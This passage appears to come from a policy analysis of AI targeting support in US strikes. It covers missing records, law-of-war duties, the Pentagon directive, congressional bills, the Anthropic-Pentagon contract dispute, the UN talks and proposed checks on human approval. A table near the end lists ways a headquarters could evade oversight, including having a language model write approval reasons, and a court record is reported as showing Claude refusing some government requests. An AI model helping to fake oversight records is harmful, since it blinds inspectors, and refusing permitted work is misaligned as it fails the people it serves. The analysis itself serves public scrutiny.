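The military's main reply is still that people make the final decision to strike, as Admiral Cooper has said. He adds that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. In October, Centcom held a symposium on reducing civilian harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

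Cooper's answer doesn't address the witnesses' point. They accept that a person approves each strike, but doubt that the approval catches enough errors. He could answer them with figures on how many nominations approvers refuse and how many of those refusals turn out to be right. Approval sometimes fails, as it did at Minab, but the critics have no figures either, and they haven't shown that it fails more often with software than without it.

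### Which records would settle the question

The US military may not know which of its strikes used AI. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night and killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Centcom's chief technology officer said that month that Maven had helped to identify the targets. Two years later, reporters asked Centcom about al-Rawi's death. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was involved, then said Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says they do not examine what technology was used to choose the target.

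This seems to conflict with the argument that such systems improve accountability because they tag every piece of data. Either nobody kept the tags for that strike, or the people who answered the question did not check them. Just Security argues that armed forces cannot recognise patterns of civilian harm unless they can trace an algorithm's output to the data behind it.

| Record | What it would show | Who probably holds it |
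|---|---|---|
| Which software handled each target, and at which step | Whether strikes that relied more on AI harmed more civilians | US commands; possibly Palantir |
| Refused nominations, with the time spent on each | What human approval catches | US commands |
| Age of the images and records behind each target | How often old data leads to a strike | US commands and intelligence agencies |
| Investigations of deaths, including witnesses' accounts | How many civilians died | US commands, Airwars, local hospitals and authorities |
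| The full Minab investigation | What Maven and its users did | The Pentagon |

Researchers would need about 600 strikes with Maven and 600 without it to distinguish reliably between a 14% and a 20% chance that a strike harms civilians. The war with Iran has involved far more strikes than that, but if Maven supported almost all of them, researchers have no comparison group. They could instead compare strikes on targets that the software proposed with strikes in which it only passed on the order, as long as the two groups had similar targets and rules.

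The public has lost access to some of these records. Africom stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and it carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November, according to DeCamp (2026), *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. But Congress still requires a yearly report on civilian harm. In the latest one, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, 2026, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*).

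Congress is also trying to obtain the Minab report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says officials considered the investigation almost complete for months, while the Pentagon said in October that it was still under way. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, so the Pentagon could delay by not declaring it complete. For other strikes, Congress could require the yearly report to state whether software had proposed the target.

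## Which rules keep a person in the chain

No treaty or US statute requires a person to approve every strike. The law of war binds the people who plan and decide on attacks. A Pentagon directive governs the design and review of weapons, and some AI companies' contracts limit what armed forces may do with their models. None of these rules sets specific limits on software that recommends a target and leaves the decision to an officer.

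### What the law of war asks of attackers

According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons and gives attackers three main duties. *Distinction* means they may aim at fighters and military objects but not at civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* are the feasible steps they must take to protect civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

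Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, states these duties most fully. The United States has not ratified it but accepts similar duties. The treaty requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack" but does not say that a person must choose each target. Some lawyers think forces may use any weapon whose attacks they can reasonably expect to comply with the law. Others think only a person can weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Anews reports that the UN human rights office has doubts about machines making such assessments, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worries that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit.

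Proportionality gives some support to the second view, because it depends on what the attacker expected and not on the result. If a commander has good reason to believe that a depot is empty, but the attack kills ten civilians sheltering inside, it may still have been lawful. If the commander expected to kill ten civilians to destroy one old lorry, the attack was unlawful even if everyone survived. Software can estimate the deaths, but someone has to decide whether the number is excessive and answer for that decision.

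The law sets no limit on how long before the strike this decision can come. A commander who has watched a road and sends a drone to hunt lorries there for five minutes can roughly foresee what it will find. If the drone hunts for six hours, a refugee convoy may come onto the road. The law also sets no minimum time for checking a target, since what is feasible depends on the circumstances. A headquarters that has had a building on its list for months must therefore do more checking than a crew with one minute to react. But armed forces usually judge for themselves whether their staff did enough.

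### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, whose current text dates from January 2023, applies earlier, when the Pentagon develops and buys a weapon. Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Pentagon created a working group to help with these reviews.

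Weapons exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences for crewed ships and bases, such as Phalanx. A drone like the Hornet would be semi-autonomous if it attacked only the lorry its operator had chosen, but would need the review if US forces wanted it to choose lorries itself. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

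The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate". A flexible word has some use, because a ship's crew with five seconds to stop a missile can't work like a staff with three days to plan a strike. But it also lets officials treat the decision to switch a weapon on as enough human judgement.

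The directive barely covers decision-support systems because it is meant to stop weapons from attacking things that no operator meant to attack, and it relies on the operator's choice of target as the safeguard. If software nominates a house and an officer clicks "accept", that counts as a person's choice, however little the officer knew about the house. DiNapoli calls this a regulatory gap and wants the Pentagon to require meaningful human control over target development as well as over the attack.

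CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring Maven's targeting functions under the directive. But Maven also tracks supplies and writes summaries, and a review that takes months would be hard to keep current because the software changes constantly. A rule limited to functions that nominate targets or match weapons to them would be more practical.

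On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This definition does not require anyone to approve each strike. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive.

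### What Congress has passed and proposed

Zaza Tsotniashvili, a Georgian professor, told Small Wars Journal that because the directive is a policy, the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise it without asking Congress (*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). The defence act for 2026 addresses part of this problem. One provision, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's notable AI clauses, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers for autonomous weapons but does not stop it from granting them.

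In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for 2027 that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise the system, stop it and return to manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although this year's budget request cut its funding by two-thirds. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

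Even this draft would allow strikes that nobody has individually approved, because a weapon that attacks unless an operator stops it could have every feature on the list.

The House of Representatives has gone further on decision support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* describes an amendment requiring a policy for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force, including target development and weaponeering. That wording would clearly cover Maven. But the Pentagon would write the policy itself and could make it undemanding. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in its statement *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft did nothing to strengthen human control of autonomous weapons.

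Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, one of several competing bills, covered much the same subjects as the Senate draft, namely autonomous killing, domestic surveillance and nuclear launch. It has not become law. The committee instead based its text largely on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and added substantial parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), concerns human judgement in the use of force by autonomous weapons. Senator Adam Schiff's rival bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), also covers semi-autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals.

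The House passed its version in July by 219 to 206, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so he could bring his text back.

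### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put an advanced AI model on the department's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It let the Pentagon use Claude for decision support, such as in Maven, but not for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026 ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, but Anthropic would not drop its two limits.

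Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. The Pentagon argued that commanders must be able to count on software to do any lawful task. PJ Media's commentary *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports evidence in the court record that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Anthropic built a version for national security work but kept the two limits. A disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad added to the Pentagon's concern.

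On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The statute at issue in California concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that it did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reposted news report, quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

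On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other, broader statute, which applies to "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motives. It also rejected the claim that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law. Both rulings stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but the September decision does not bar the rest of the government from using it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

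Other companies accepted broader terms. Shortly after the break in February, OpenAI announced an agreement that allowed use for all lawful purposes. It published a clause under which its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Press reports described similar "lawful use" terms for xAI and Google.

An "any lawful use" term leaves autonomous weapons limited mainly by a directive that the Pentagon itself can revise, because no US law bans them. OpenAI has said its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, but outsiders can't confirm this without the full text. The Pentagon also has a fair point that voters don't elect AI companies, and a company could drop its limits as freely as it set them. A statute would address both objections, because elected legislators would set the limits and neither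 the Pentagon nor a company could change them alone.

Current White House policy, set in June, is that no company may be able to prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many see the policy as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

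### The UN talks and voluntary commitments

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the members' review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

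About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and a single objection can block an agreement because the members decide by consensus. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reports that Ukraine supported a protocol or was open to one, although its forces already use drones with some autonomy. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

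The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Such a treaty would cover weapons that engage targets on their own, but not software that helps people decide what to attack. Lavender reportedly marked people for attack, but officers approved the strikes, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered it.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty without the countries that object. Some observers and former military officials have raised this option, according to the Greek site InfoCom (2026). States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States and Russia have joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could pressure other countries but would not bind the armies most likely to use such weapons.

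Two voluntary efforts do cover decision support. The first is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries backed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the outcome, and the United States and China did not. The second is a political declaration that the US government launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have joined. Under the declaration, armed forces should test military AI, train its users to avoid automation bias and have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, but nobody inspects whether they do.

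### Pledges on nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Russia has made no similar pledge.

A 2024 White House framework went further and, as DiNapoli describes, barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. Trump's June 2026 order rescinded the memorandum behind that framework "and associated guidance", which seems to include this rule. The order's classified annex may contain a replacement.

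The Senate draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not cover nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The ban also would not stop software from giving a false warning. A president with ten minutes to respond to one would still decide personally, but would be relying on information from the software. The 2024 wording was better on this point because it also covered informing the president.

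### Four possible limits on decision support

Rules for decision support could apply to the person who gives approval as well as to the software. Four proposals would do this in different ways, but an armed force that wanted to act faster could evade any of them.

| Proposal | How an inspector could check it | How a headquarters could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Compare the times at which an officer opened and closed each request | Open ten requests at once and wait |
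| Logged reasons | Question officers about a random sample of approvals | Paste in a standard sentence or have a language model write one |
| Limit on targets per approver | Count the approvals under each officer's login | Share logins, or approve several buildings as one target |
| Independent testing | Have outside testers choose the conditions and repeat the tests after updates | Test in easy conditions, then change the software |

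A two-minute minimum review time per target would limit an officer to 240 approvals in an eight-hour shift. If the officer opens ten requests together, each may get only 12 seconds of attention even though the log shows two minutes, so the software would have to allow only one open request at a time. The rule would also have to exempt missile defence, where two minutes is far too long, and commanders may try to widen that exemption.

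Logged reasons are useful only if someone reads them, but an inspector doesn't have to read them all. If officers made 10% of their approvals without a real check, a random sample of 40 approvals would include at least one of that kind about 98% of the time. The inspector would still have to recognise it, so the log should also preserve what the officer saw on the screen.

A September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons already requires anyone who rejects a commander's request to give a signed explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo covers the approval of equipment, not strikes. If a targeting staff adopted the same rule, refusing a strike would take more work than approving one. Requiring a reason for both would remove that bias toward approval.

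A limit on targets per approver is the easiest rule to measure and would take fewer people than it may seem. If each approver made 30 decisions a day, a force striking 342 targets a day, the average in Iran, would need 12 approvers, or 57 if they rejected four nominations for every one they approved. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would take 800 approvers, so the limit would in practice force the Army to give up that goal or hire many more people.

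Independent testing of the software could catch faults that no approver would notice in time. It conflicts with current US policy more than the other proposals do, because Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Testers could keep up by repeating a short set of hard cases, such as decoys, snow and outdated building records, after each update and doing a full test less often.

Congress or an inspector general could enforce all four rules if they had access to the logs.
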